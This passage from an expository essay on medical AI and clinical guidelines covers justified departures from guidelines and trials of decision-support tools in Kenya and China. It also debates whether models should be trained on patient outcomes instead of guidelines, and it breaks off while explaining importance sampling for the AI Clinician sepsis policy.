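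Experts have begun to compile lists of known prescribing cascades, including ThinkCascades. Guideline writers could turn each entry into a rule, such as "if a patient on diltiazem develops swollen legs, first consider whether the diltiazem is the cause". Some patients don't fit a guideline only because nobody has yet written in the exception that covers them, and a better guideline would include it.

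### How often departures are justified

Doctors in every clinic sometimes have good reason to depart from guidelines, but they also forget things and make excuses. Several studies have tried to separate the justified departures from the rest.

Stephen Persell and colleagues let American doctors record a medical reason when they did not follow one of 16 quality measures, and a panel of peers reviewed the reasons. Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010) reports that the doctors recorded 650 exceptions over seven months, 36 of them without any medical reason. Of the other 614, the panel judged 93.6% appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain. The inappropriate share was highest in diabetes, at 10.8%, and zero in heart failure. After feedback, doctors changed the patient's care in eight of the 19 inappropriate cases.

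These doctors knew that colleagues might read their reasons, and they had no money at stake. The result also covers only the departures that doctors chose to record and explain, so it would leave out cases where a doctor forgot to prescribe a drug.

Karen Kmetik and colleagues (2011) studied the electronic records of 47,075 patients with coronary artery disease at five American practices, using four measures that each recommended a drug. Only 3.5% of patients for whom a measure recommended a drug had a recorded exception and went without it. In other cases the measure appeared not to have been met, because the software found neither a prescription nor an exception. When reviewers read a random sample of these charts by hand, they found a prescription or an exception in 74.6% of them.

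So about three-quarters of the failures occurred because the software missed information. This should worry medical AI developers who label past decisions as right or wrong with a program that reads only the coded parts of the record, because many of the decisions they label wrong will have been right. The finding casts less doubt on the large American survey of missed care, because its reviewers read the charts themselves.

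Britain's Quality and Outcomes Framework tied doctors' pay to performance, but a practice could report a patient as an exception, which removed the patient from the calculation at no cost to the practice. In the first year the median exception rate was 6%, according to Healthcare Economist's *Pay for Performance Programs in the United Kingdom* (2009). A practice's exception rate was also the strongest predictor of its reported achievement, and a few practices seem to have got high scores by excluding large numbers of patients. Most practices did not, and by 2008–2009 the median rate across 8,229 English practices, measured on 37 indicators, was only 2.7%.

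About 41% of the exceptions recorded that year were logistical, 30% were cases in which the patient had declined the care, and 19% were clinical contraindications. Patient refusal was therefore a more common reason than contraindication, although it is the reason an AI model is least likely to find in a case description.

Reviews summarised in *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities* found that excepted patients were slightly more likely to be old, poor and ill with several diseases, and more likely to die within the following year. Doctors may have been sparing frail patients treatment that could no longer help them, or giving up on patients who were hard to treat, and the death rates can't distinguish the two.

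### Scoring a justified exception

How a score treats exceptions determines what an assistant trained on it learns. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care* suggests defining high quality as the ability to tell exceptions from regular cases. Suppose ten patients have heart attacks. Seven receive aspirin, two miss it through oversight, and one rightly goes without it because of an allergy.

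| Treatment of the allergic patient in the score | Adherence |
|---|---|
| Counted as a failure | 7 ÷ 10 = 70% |
| Left out | 7 ÷ 9 = 78% |
| Counted as a success | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |

Developers can leave an allergic patient out or count the correct decision for that patient as a success. The choice matters for training, though it looks trivial for a hospital, because the model gets practice at recognising allergies only in the second case. MedGuideX counts correct decisions as successes when the guideline states the exception, but it scores a correct departure that the guideline does not mention the same as a careless one.

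### Doctors and their relatives as patients

*A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines about medicines less often than otherwise similar patients, despite their greater access to medical knowledge. The study used Swedish administrative data on 63 guidelines. Adherence was 54.4% among patients without a doctor in the family and 3.8 percentage points lower among those with one.

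Doctors may know when a guideline doesn't apply and make sure their families get more individual care. Kaul and Khurshid favour this reading and describe the study as evidence about how physicians treat their own relatives. But the study compared groups of patients, so the comparison does not depend on who treated them. The reading still has some support, because Finkelstein and colleagues found a larger gap for recommendations with a weaker clinical motivation. Informed patients seem to have been more willing to skip less important advice.

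Doctors' families may also adhere less because they are healthier in ways that administrative data miss. They would then need some of the drugs less, and probably the marginal ones least of all. They may dislike taking medicines more than other people do, and departing from the guideline for that reason would be justified if it reflects their informed wishes. Or doctors may be overconfident about their own health and manage it casually. We cannot tell from lower adherence alone whether these families were better off.

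The study is stronger evidence about the role of ignorance. If patients missed recommended care mainly because they or their doctors did not know about it, having a doctor in the family should have raised adherence, and it did not. An AI assistant that only supplies the guideline may therefore raise adherence less than the size of the gap suggests. The study does not show that doctors' families were right every time they departed from the guidelines. Their care differed from the guidelines about half the time, whereas Kmetik's reviewers and software found valid reasons for withholding a drug in only a small share of patients. The two studies covered different drugs and countries, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that ordinary forgetting and reluctance also explain many of the departures in the Swedish study.

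### When an assistant should depart

Whether an assistant should ever depart from a rule depends on how well it can identify the patients whom the rule does not fit. Suppose the rule helps a share 1 − m of patients by an amount b each, and harms the remaining share m by h each. An assistant that always follows the rule then produces, per patient,

> always follow = (1 − m)·b − m·h

Now let the assistant depart when it thinks the rule does not fit. It spots true misfits at rate s and wrongly departs at rate f for patients whom the rule would have helped. If a departure means no treatment and yields zero, the average becomes

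> allow departures = (1 − m)·(1 − f)·b − m·(1 − s)·h

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the gain from allowing departures:

> gain = m·s·h − (1 − m)·f·b

Departing pays if m·s·h is greater than (1 − m)·f·b. With m = 0.1, h = b and s = 0.8, the result for 1,000 patients is:

| | f = 0.05 | f = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Misfits spared harm | 80 | 80 |
| Other patients who lose the benefit | 45 | 90 |
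| Net result, in patients | +35 | −10 |

In both columns, the assistant detects four out of five patients whom the guideline does not fit. Raising its false alarm rate from 5% to 10% makes it worse than always following the guideline, because patients who fit the guideline outnumber the others nine to one. The break-even point is a false alarm rate of about 8.9%.

When h = b, the condition is met if more than half of all departures are right, which is the same test that applies to a doctor who overrides a formula. At f = 0.05, 80 of the 125 departures (64%) are right. The doctors in Persell's study easily passed this test, at least for the departures they explained.

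The acceptable rate of false alarms depends heavily on the patient and the rule. Suppose that the 3.5% of exceptions in Kmetik's study is roughly the share of patients whom the rule does not fit for a well-supported heart drug. An assistant that spots 80% of them does more good than harm only if it wrongly departs from the rule for fewer than 3% of the other patients. For a patient like Boyd's, a given recommendation might be wrong 40% of the time. The same assistant could then wrongly depart for up to half of the patients who fit the rule and still do more good than harm. If the rule does three times as much harm to patients it does not fit as it does good to others, the limit in the original example rises from 8.9% to 27%. It would therefore be a mistake to apply one policy on departures to all patients. An assistant should rarely withhold aspirin from a 55-year-old with a heart attack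 and no other illness, and should be much more willing to question the eleventh drug for an 87-year-old.

The formula leaves out several possibilities. A departure can do better than zero, as when the physician cut the furosemide and the patient improved, or worse, if the assistant replaces a sound treatment with a dangerous one. The assistant can also take a middle course, such as asking what the patient wants or telling the doctor why the rule may not fit. This makes false alarms less harmful because the doctor can dismiss them, although clinicians in the Kenyan trial did not always have good reason for how they responded to an assistant's alerts.

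The largest practical difficulty is that developers have to know s and f. A test that takes its answers from the guideline cannot measure either, since it marks every unlisted departure as wrong. Persell's method could help, with the assistant recording a reason for each departure and doctors reviewing a sample. The doctors would also have to review some cases in which the assistant followed the guideline, because those cases contain all the misfits it failed to notice. Persell's reviewers needed less than five minutes per case, but they read 65 cases for each change in a patient's care, or up to about five hours of work.

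### The legal position of guidelines

Guidelines do not bind doctors, even as a minimum standard. Kaul and Khurshid cite the American Law Institute, a body of legal experts that restates American common law, which recently revised its account of medical negligence. Under the revised account, following a guideline may give a doctor a defence against a malpractice claim, but departing from one is not in itself negligent. Courts have similarly held that drug labels do not define the standard of care, and in some fields 30% to 80% of drug use is for purposes the label does not cover.

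The law thus permits justified departures, but it makes adherence easier to defend. If a patient is harmed, a doctor who followed the guideline can cite it, while one who departed from it has to defend the decision on its merits. Kaul and Khurshid conclude that AI answers based on guidelines may be defensible without being accurate.

A developer who thinks along the same lines would do the sum above differently. In the example with a 5% false alarm rate, departing from the guideline spares 80 patients from harm. Those patients would have had weak claims if they had been harmed, because the assistant would have been following the guideline. The 45 patients who lose a benefit could all complain that the assistant ignored the guideline. The developer therefore drops m·s·h from the calculation and keeps (1 − m)·f·b, so the safest product for the developer never departs, even though patients would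 be better off if it did. Doctors may reinforce this by preferring an assistant whose advice protects them from blame.

It is uncertain how strong this pressure is. Kaul and Khurshid describe rules for American clinicians, and courts may treat software companies differently. Clinicians have also long worked under a similar asymmetry, and their adherence is still far from complete. But developers may feel the pressure more, because they mostly see test scores, while a clinician who departs from a guideline sees the patient, who may be grateful.

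Those scores push in the same direction as the law. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), from Google and the medical publisher BMJ, turned 436 entries in BMJ Best Practice into 4,561 scenarios and used a model to score how well answers adhered to the recommendations. Some of its tests check whether models can adapt when guidance differs between countries or changes over time, which they still had trouble doing. Such tests reward a model for finding the right guideline. Developers who want to reward it for recognising a patient whom that guideline would harm need cases whose answers don't come from guidelines. GUIDER's developers accept in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* that clinicians must assess safety separately.

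## Studies of AI assistants that measured both care and patient outcomes

A benchmark can measure how closely an assistant's advice matches a guideline, but only a study in working clinics can show whether the advice changes patients' care and improves their outcomes. Few studies have measured both care and outcomes, and most of those tested software much simpler than a language model.

### Rule-based reminders

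Clinical decision support systems prompt clinicians during treatment, for example with a pop-up when a vaccination is due. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials of such systems, with about 1.2 million patients. On average, the systems raised the share of patients who received recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In a typical control group, 39% of patients received that care, so a typical system would raise that to about 45%.

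A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 to 62 points, and Kwan and colleagues could explain little of the variation. Gains were about three points larger where adherence started low, and almost five points larger for systems that made clinicians record a reason for not following the advice.

There is much less evidence on patients' health. Only 30 trials reported a yes-or-no clinical endpoint. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.7 points worse to 1.9 points better. Some endpoints were deaths or blood clots, but others were intermediate results, such as reaching a blood pressure target.

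In an editorial on the review, Sarkar and Samal called the systems' performance disappointing. They pointed out that a reminder does not give a clinician more time, or get patients to keep appointments and follow advice. The effects would be small without these obstacles too. Even for a treatment that prevents two deaths per 100 patients, a gain of 5.8 percentage points in adherence lowers mortality by only 0.12 percentage points. The median trial in the review had about 2,200 patients, far too few to detect such a change.

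*Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) found that clinicians also ignore much of the advice, using these systems on 34% of the occasions when they could have. Only 55 of 443 otherwise eligible studies reported usage. When a trial finds no benefit and does not report usage, readers cannot tell whether the advice was bad or clinicians did not read it. In *Effectiveness of Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Aksu, Gashi and colleagues (2026) give the protocol for a review of randomised trials of guideline-based systems, but they have not yet published the review.

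### AI Consult in 2025

The fullest evidence on a language model comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with about three years of training, instead of a doctor. In 2019 and 2020 Penda built decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic records. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that guideline adherence rose within a year from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Penda was making other improvements at the same time, so the decision trees may not account for the whole increase.

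Penda's later tool, AI Consult, covers every kind of visit. As the clinician completes each part of the record, OpenAI's GPT-4o receives that part and a prompt summarising the relevant guidelines. It returns a green mark for no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but don't have to follow it. Penda instructed GPT-4o, a general model, through the prompt, so studies of AI Consult test guideline-based advice, not the guideline-based rewards used to train MedGuideX and GUIDER.

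In early 2025 Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues analysed nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits for errors in four areas. Two language models then rated the records using the same instructions.

| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | Physicians' ratings | GPT-4.1's ratings | o3's ratings |
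|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

By the physicians' count, AI Consult prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits. Together with the 12.7% reduction, this implies that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%. Both rates are high for a clinic network that had reported over 90% adherence. The adherence figure is several years older and covers specific guidelines, while the physicians judged everything in the treatment plan. They also agreed only modestly about which visits contained an error. Still, the contrast suggests that a high adherence score can leave out much of a clinician's work.

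The language models' ratings showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings did in most areas. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an instance of Goodhart's law, because a language model also assessed the notes during the visits. Clinicians with AI Consult had, in effect, practised with feedback from a similar grader.

Physicians may share this bias, since they also saw only the record. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. Some of the apparent drop in errors, particularly in history-taking, may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

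Penda also made the alerts a target. It tracked how often each clinician finished a visit with a red alert still showing, told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues, and coached them. The share of such visits fell to about 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other group, where the software logged alerts without displaying them. A clinician can clear an alert by changing the treatment or by adding a sentence to the notes. Still, the colours were related to treatment errors, which physicians found in 68% of the visits that ended on red for treatment, 54% that ended on yellow and 34% that ended on green.

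The coaching seems to have mattered, because in the first month, before it began, treatment errors were only 4.3% less frequent with AI Consult, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. The calls also showed that patients who had received drugs the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). They may have been satisfied because they left with medicine, whether or not they needed it, so patients' behaviour may be a misleading measure of outcomes.

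OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff were among the authors.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial, funded by the Gates Foundation and designed around patient outcomes. Only three of the researchers, all from Penda, had worked on the earlier study. They randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which group each patient was in, then decided whether each reported problem was a treatment failure.

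A treatment failure could be a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a death. Safety events also included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions. These are faults in care, so the trial's main outcome partly measured the quality of care as well as patients' health.

| | AI Consult | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
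| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admissions or deaths | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

Slightly more patients in the AI group had a treatment failure, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures without mentioning that the unadjusted count was higher in the AI group.

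### Why the raw and adjusted results point in different directions

Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The most likely cause is that the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 in the control group. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failures were more common at the clinics that supplied most of the AI patients, the AI group would have a higher failure rate overall even if the tool helped at every clinic.

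An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

| Treatment failures | AI Consult | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic where failures are common | 120 of 4,000 (3.0%) | 80 of 2,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic where failures are rare | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) | 40 of 4,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 135 of 6,000 (2.25%) | 120 of 6,000 (2.0%) |

Failures are a quarter less common with AI Consult at each clinic but more common when the clinics are combined, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The adjustment compares patients within the same clinic, so it shows the reduction in failures.

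Differences between clinicians may also contribute. If a few clinicians in the AI group saw many patients and had unusually many failures, they would account for much of the raw total, but the statistical model would attribute part of the excess to them.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate, because the patients were so unevenly spread and the researchers used this adjustment in their main analysis. Estimates from 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured AI Consult. However, the adjusted estimate relies on a model fitted to only 196 failures among 103 clinicians, or about two each. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group but only 29 in the control group, which could matter when failures are this rare. The trial's results are compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or a small harm.

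### What happened to the care

The same physicians rated the documentation of 2,000 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, for the completeness of the notes and for the treatment plan.

The actions that the researchers could count showed no such improvement:

| | AI Consult | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Feverish patients who received antibiotics | 76% | 79% |
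| Feverish patients whose antibiotic treatment was correct, including correctly withheld | 42% | 46% |
| Antimalarial prescriptions given without a positive test | 6 of 30 | 7 of 29 |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Of these, patients who started treatment | 17% | 24% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The antibiotic rows cover only 315 patients, so a moderate improvement or deterioration could have gone unnoticed. Antibiotics cost $0.15 less per patient in the AI group, perhaps because clinicians chose cheaper drugs. The model cost $0.04 per patient.

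The trial is not a clean example of adherence rising without any benefit to patients, because the improvement was in the panel's ratings of the records. Better-rated treatment plans may well mean better treatment. But for antibiotics and malaria, where guidelines are fairly specific, the trial found no detectable change in what patients received, and without a change in treatment, a change in outcomes is unlikely.

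### How clinicians responded to red alerts

The panel also reviewed the advice in 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, and the panel judged 71.6% of their responses unjustified.

| Clinician's response | Alerts | Responses the panel considered justified |
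|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

The 71.6% figure overstates how often clinicians ignored good advice, because most of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who had partly followed it. Outright rejection was still justified in only 8% of cases. In Persell's study, by contrast, peers approved 93.6% of the medical reasons that American doctors gave for departing from a quality measure. Those doctors had stopped to record a reason, whereas the 232 rejections in Nairobi presumably include many cases where the clinician was busy, had already sent the patient to the pharmacy or did not read the alert properly.

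The panel may have been too harsh, since it had not met the patients. In the earlier study, one clinician complained that AI Consult flagged injections in red even after a note that the patient could not keep medicine down because of vomiting. Overriding the flag is justified in a case like that. But overrides generally have to be right more than half the time to help patients, and these clinicians' overrides appear to have been right far less often than that.

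Clinicians in the trial could ignore AI Consult, and the researchers added no incentives to use it. The trial is therefore a realistic test of installing such a tool in a clinic, but it provides only weak evidence about the quality of the advice.

### Why outcome trials in primary care are so large

The result was imprecise largely because Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the treatment failure rate, from 2% to 1%, and few interventions in primary care have so large an effect. They attribute the imprecision partly to a lower event rate than they had anticipated, but treatment failed in 2% of control patients, the rate they had planned for.

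A standard formula gives the number of patients required in each group:

> patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the failure rate without the tool and p₂ is the rate with it. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the failure rate falls from 2% to 1%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300.

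Two corrections raise this number. Patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each adds less information than an unrelated patient would. The researchers multiplied by 1.5 to allow for this. They also expected to lose touch with 10% of patients, which means dividing by 0.9. The result is about 3,900 patients per group, or 7,700 in all, not far from the trial's target of 9,000.

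A trial needs roughly four times as many patients to detect half the difference between the two rates, and even a good assistant can have a small effect. In an invented example, 20 of every 1,000 patients have a treatment failure, and better care could prevent ten of those failures. If the assistant spots five of the ten and clinicians act on half of its warnings, it prevents 2.5 failures per 1,000 patients, and the failure rate falls from 2% to 1.75%.

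| Event | Rate without the tool | Rate with it | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, halved | 2.0% | 1.0% | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure, cut by a quarter | 2.0% | 1.5% | 36,000 |
| Treatment failure, cut by an eighth | 2.0% | 1.75% | 154,000 |
| Hospital admission or death, cut by a quarter | 0.4% | 0.3% | 182,000 |
| Death after a serious hospital emergency, cut by a quarter | 10.0% | 7.5% | 6,700 |

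All five rows use the same corrections. The trial's adjusted estimate was a reduction of about a quarter, and confirming that reduction would take nearly four times as many patients. Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care conditions clear up by themselves, so even much better clinical reasoning may change outcomes only a little. About 60% of the patients in the trial had a fever or an infection. For chronic diseases, the benefits of treatment can come too late for a short trial to measure. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes over years, and a 14-day follow-up would miss nearly all of that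 benefit.

Some features of the trial probably made the effect smaller still. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could pass on what they had learned, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to AI Consult. Penda's standards were also higher than those of many clinics, which left less to improve. The trial used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and current ones would probably give better advice. Better advice alone would not make clinicians follow it, though, or make serious events more common.

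### A trial in which care and outcomes both improved

Hospital patients with a recent stroke are a more promising group because they face a substantial risk of another one and effective preventive drugs exist. In *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, Zhang, Ding, Jing and colleagues (2026) randomised 77 Chinese hospitals (21,603 patients) to use a stroke decision support system or continue usual care. The software analysed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended evidence-based treatments. The main outcome was a new stroke, a heart attack or death from vascular disease.

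The American Heart Association's *GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2024), a summary of the trial's early results, reports that after three months, patients at the hospitals with the AI decision support system had significantly fewer new vascular events, and their care had also improved. NeuroNews' *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025) also reports fewer deaths.

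This is the best evidence so far that software recommending evidence-based treatment can improve patients' health as well as their care. Randomising the hospitals largely removes the marker effect that complicates ordinary hospital comparisons, because better-run hospitals were no more likely to receive the system. But the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the treatment recommendations, since reading a scan correctly or identifying the cause of a stroke could help a patient even if adherence to guidelines stayed the same. Staff also knew which hospitals had the system, which may have affected how they worked.

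The stroke and Kenyan results are compatible. The stroke system dealt with one dangerous disease, for which trials have identified treatments that work within weeks. AI Consult dealt with everything from colds to high blood pressure, and most of its patients were going to get better anyway.

### Emanuel and Khosla against Ranji

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published an essay by the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and two co-authors. Its opening, reproduced on Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, states that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks. One is "prescribing guideline-concordant treatment", so the essay counts adherence itself as good care. The essay also argues that once AI is consistently better than people at a task, it does better alone than with a person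 checking it, because the person's corrections make the result worse.

The essay predicts that AI will do some clinical work autonomously by 2030, according to epocrates. Neal Khosla, one of its co-authors, has an interest in the matter. He runs a health technology company, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, took the opposite view in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), insisting that physicians "have to be in the loop".

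Ranji objected that the essay's evidence mostly concerned individual processes and simulated patients, and offered the Kenyan trial as a counterexample in which "the process improved, but the outcome did not". He is right that the trial does not prove that patients benefited, and right to ask for such proof before AI replaces clinicians. But his summary oversimplifies the results, because the trial could not rule out a worthwhile improvement in outcomes, and the process improved mainly in the panel's ratings of the notes and plans.

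The red-alert results give Emanuel and Khosla some support that Ranji does not discuss. If a panel of doctors considers 92% of the advice sound and most of the clinicians' responses to it unjustified, the clinicians may well have performed worse than the AI. But this evidence covers only red alerts, and the panel's approval is again a judgement about process, not patient outcomes. Nobody knows whether patients would have done better if clinicians had followed every alert, including the 4.2% with unsafe or inappropriate advice.

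AI Consult also depended on clinicians for its information. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public that she thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and recommended checking his heart. She listened with a stethoscope, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have sent him home without the alert, but GPT-4o could not have detected the sound without her examination.

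Similarly, Google's AMIE matched or beat physicians in simulated visits, but the patients were played by actors, so the study could not measure effects on health. A direct test of Emanuel and Khosla's claim would compare patient outcomes under AI alone, clinicians alone and the two together. The Kenyan trial had no AI-only group. Adding one to a primary care trial would require even more patients than the calculation above, because the trial would have to detect differences among three groups instead of two.

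## Training on patient outcomes instead of guidelines, or alongside them

The trials in Kenya and China measured patient outcomes only after developers had built their assistants. Kaul and Khurshid want developers to use outcomes much earlier, to train models as well as test them. They compare today with the 1990s, when evidence-based medicine began to replace individual experts' opinions with data, and researchers began to look beyond laboratory values to results such as deaths from heart disease. In their view, medical AI has gone back to relying on opinions and texts.

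### The case for outcomes

If the guideline is the right answer by definition, a model that gives better advice than the guideline is marked wrong, and its developers cannot distinguish it from a model that has made a mistake. Kaul and Khurshid therefore think the long-term goal should be for AI to "help write clinical practice guidelines", not just to read and cite them. They also point out that an American physician typically spends about as long in residency as in medical school, watching what treatments do to patients, while most medical models learn about this only from text.

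One proposal is to train models on records that follow individual patients over time, then test them on completed randomised trials. A developer would describe a trial to the model and ask it to predict the result, which works only if the result was not in its training data. ACCORD, in which intensive blood sugar treatment increased deaths, would have been a good test. Patients with lower blood sugar had fewer complications in ordinary practice, so a model trained on their records might well have predicted the opposite result.

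Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, makes a related argument mathematically. A policy, π, is a rule that assigns a treatment T to a patient with characteristics X. The patient wants the policy that does the most good:

> best policy = the π that maximises the expected value of U(T, X)

U is the patient's utility, meaning how good the result is by that patient's own lights. A model that imitates clinicians solves a different problem:

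> imitation policy = the π that stays closest to π₀, what clinicians usually do

Weisenthal imagines a community of doctors who prescribe statins based only on cholesterol level. A model that copied them perfectly would not account for heart attacks or side effects, because nothing in its training would measure them.

Training a model to match a guideline is also a form of imitation, because the model learns to copy the recommendations of the committee that wrote it. When the committee relied on trials that counted deaths, as it did for aspirin, the guideline carries at least some information about U.

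Kaul and Khurshid reply to six objections. They argue that models already train on sensitive records, so training on outcomes raises no new kind of privacy problem. They concede that medical databases are fragmented and that most of the data now available is text, and suggest a gradual shift over years. They accept that trials can be small, lose participants and enrol unusual patients, but think a model can learn to correct for a trial's design. They also expect better knowledge of treatment to help with tasks such as note-taking, not displace them. The sixth objection is that any usable product must conform to guidelines, and their reply to it is the least satisfying. They say AI should help resolve medical controversies instead of spreading them, but this doesn't explain how doctors would come to trust a model that disagrees with a guideline.

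None of the six concerns the biggest difficulty with learning from records, which is that doctors do not choose treatments at random.

### How severity misleads a model

Suppose 2,000 patients with a serious infection receive either drug A or drug B. Drug B works better for everyone, but it is scarce, so doctors mostly give it to the sickest.

| | Deaths on drug A | Deaths on drug B |
|---|---|---|
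| Milder cases | 45 of 900 (5%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Severe cases | 40 of 100 (40%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| Everyone | 85 of 1,000 (8.5%) | 274 of 1,000 (27.4%) |

Drug B has the lower death rate in both rows, yet its overall death rate is three times drug A's because of confounding by severity. If a developer rewards a model with +100 for each survivor and −100 for each death, and the model's inputs omit severity, the average reward is 83 for drug A and 45 for drug B, so the model learns to recommend drug A. If all 2,000 patients took drug A, 450 would die, compared with the 359 who died under the doctors' choices.

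A model that compares patients of equal severity gets the right answer only if the records include severity. Doctors react to many things that nobody writes down, such as how a patient looks from the end of the bed. Weisenthal stresses that no one can ever tell from the data alone whether such a factor is missing.

High adherence to a guideline also makes it harder to learn from patient records whether the guideline is right. When nearly all doctors follow a recommendation, the records contain few similar patients who received different care, so a model has little to compare.

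### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn how to treat patients from data on who survived concerned sepsis, an infection that causes the organs to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional rule, which is to aim for an average arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluids until they stop helping, and add vasopressors if the patient is still in shock. Doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors, so a system that learned from patient outcomes could help.

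Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built such a system from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They proceeded in five steps:

1. **States.** They cut each patient's record into four-hour blocks, with 48 variables such as blood pressure and laboratory results. A program sorted the blocks into 750 groups of patients in similar condition, and the researchers added two end states, death and discharge.
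2. **Actions.** They divided fluids and vasopressors into five dose levels each, including none, which gives 25 combinations.
3. **Transitions.** They counted how often patients in each state who received each combination moved to every other state. They dropped transitions seen fewer than five times, so that the system would choose among treatments doctors gave fairly often.
4. **Reward.** A patient who was alive after 90 days earned +100 and one who had died earned −100. Nothing in between counted.
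5. **Solution.** A program calculated the long-run value of each action in each state and chose the best.

The value of an action a in state s is

> Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)]

T is the probability of moving to state s′, R is the reward on arrival, and V is the value of continuing from there. If an action led straight to discharge and survival in 80% of cases and to death in 20%, its value would be 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. The factor of 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less.

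The resulting policy gave less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors did. The researchers then applied it to the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units, using survival to discharge as the outcome because 90-day survival was not available. They estimated the policy's value at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors.

Ignoring the small discount, a policy's value is 100 − 200 × its death rate, so 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8%. In the test hospitals, 16.4% of patients died. The estimate therefore implies that different doses of two familiar treatments would roughly halve deaths from sepsis. An effect this large should raise doubts about the method, especially since Komorowski and colleagues note that all attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had failed.

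### Judging a policy that nobody has used

No patient in the records had received the AI's treatment plan, so the researchers estimated its value with importance sampling. This method gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done:

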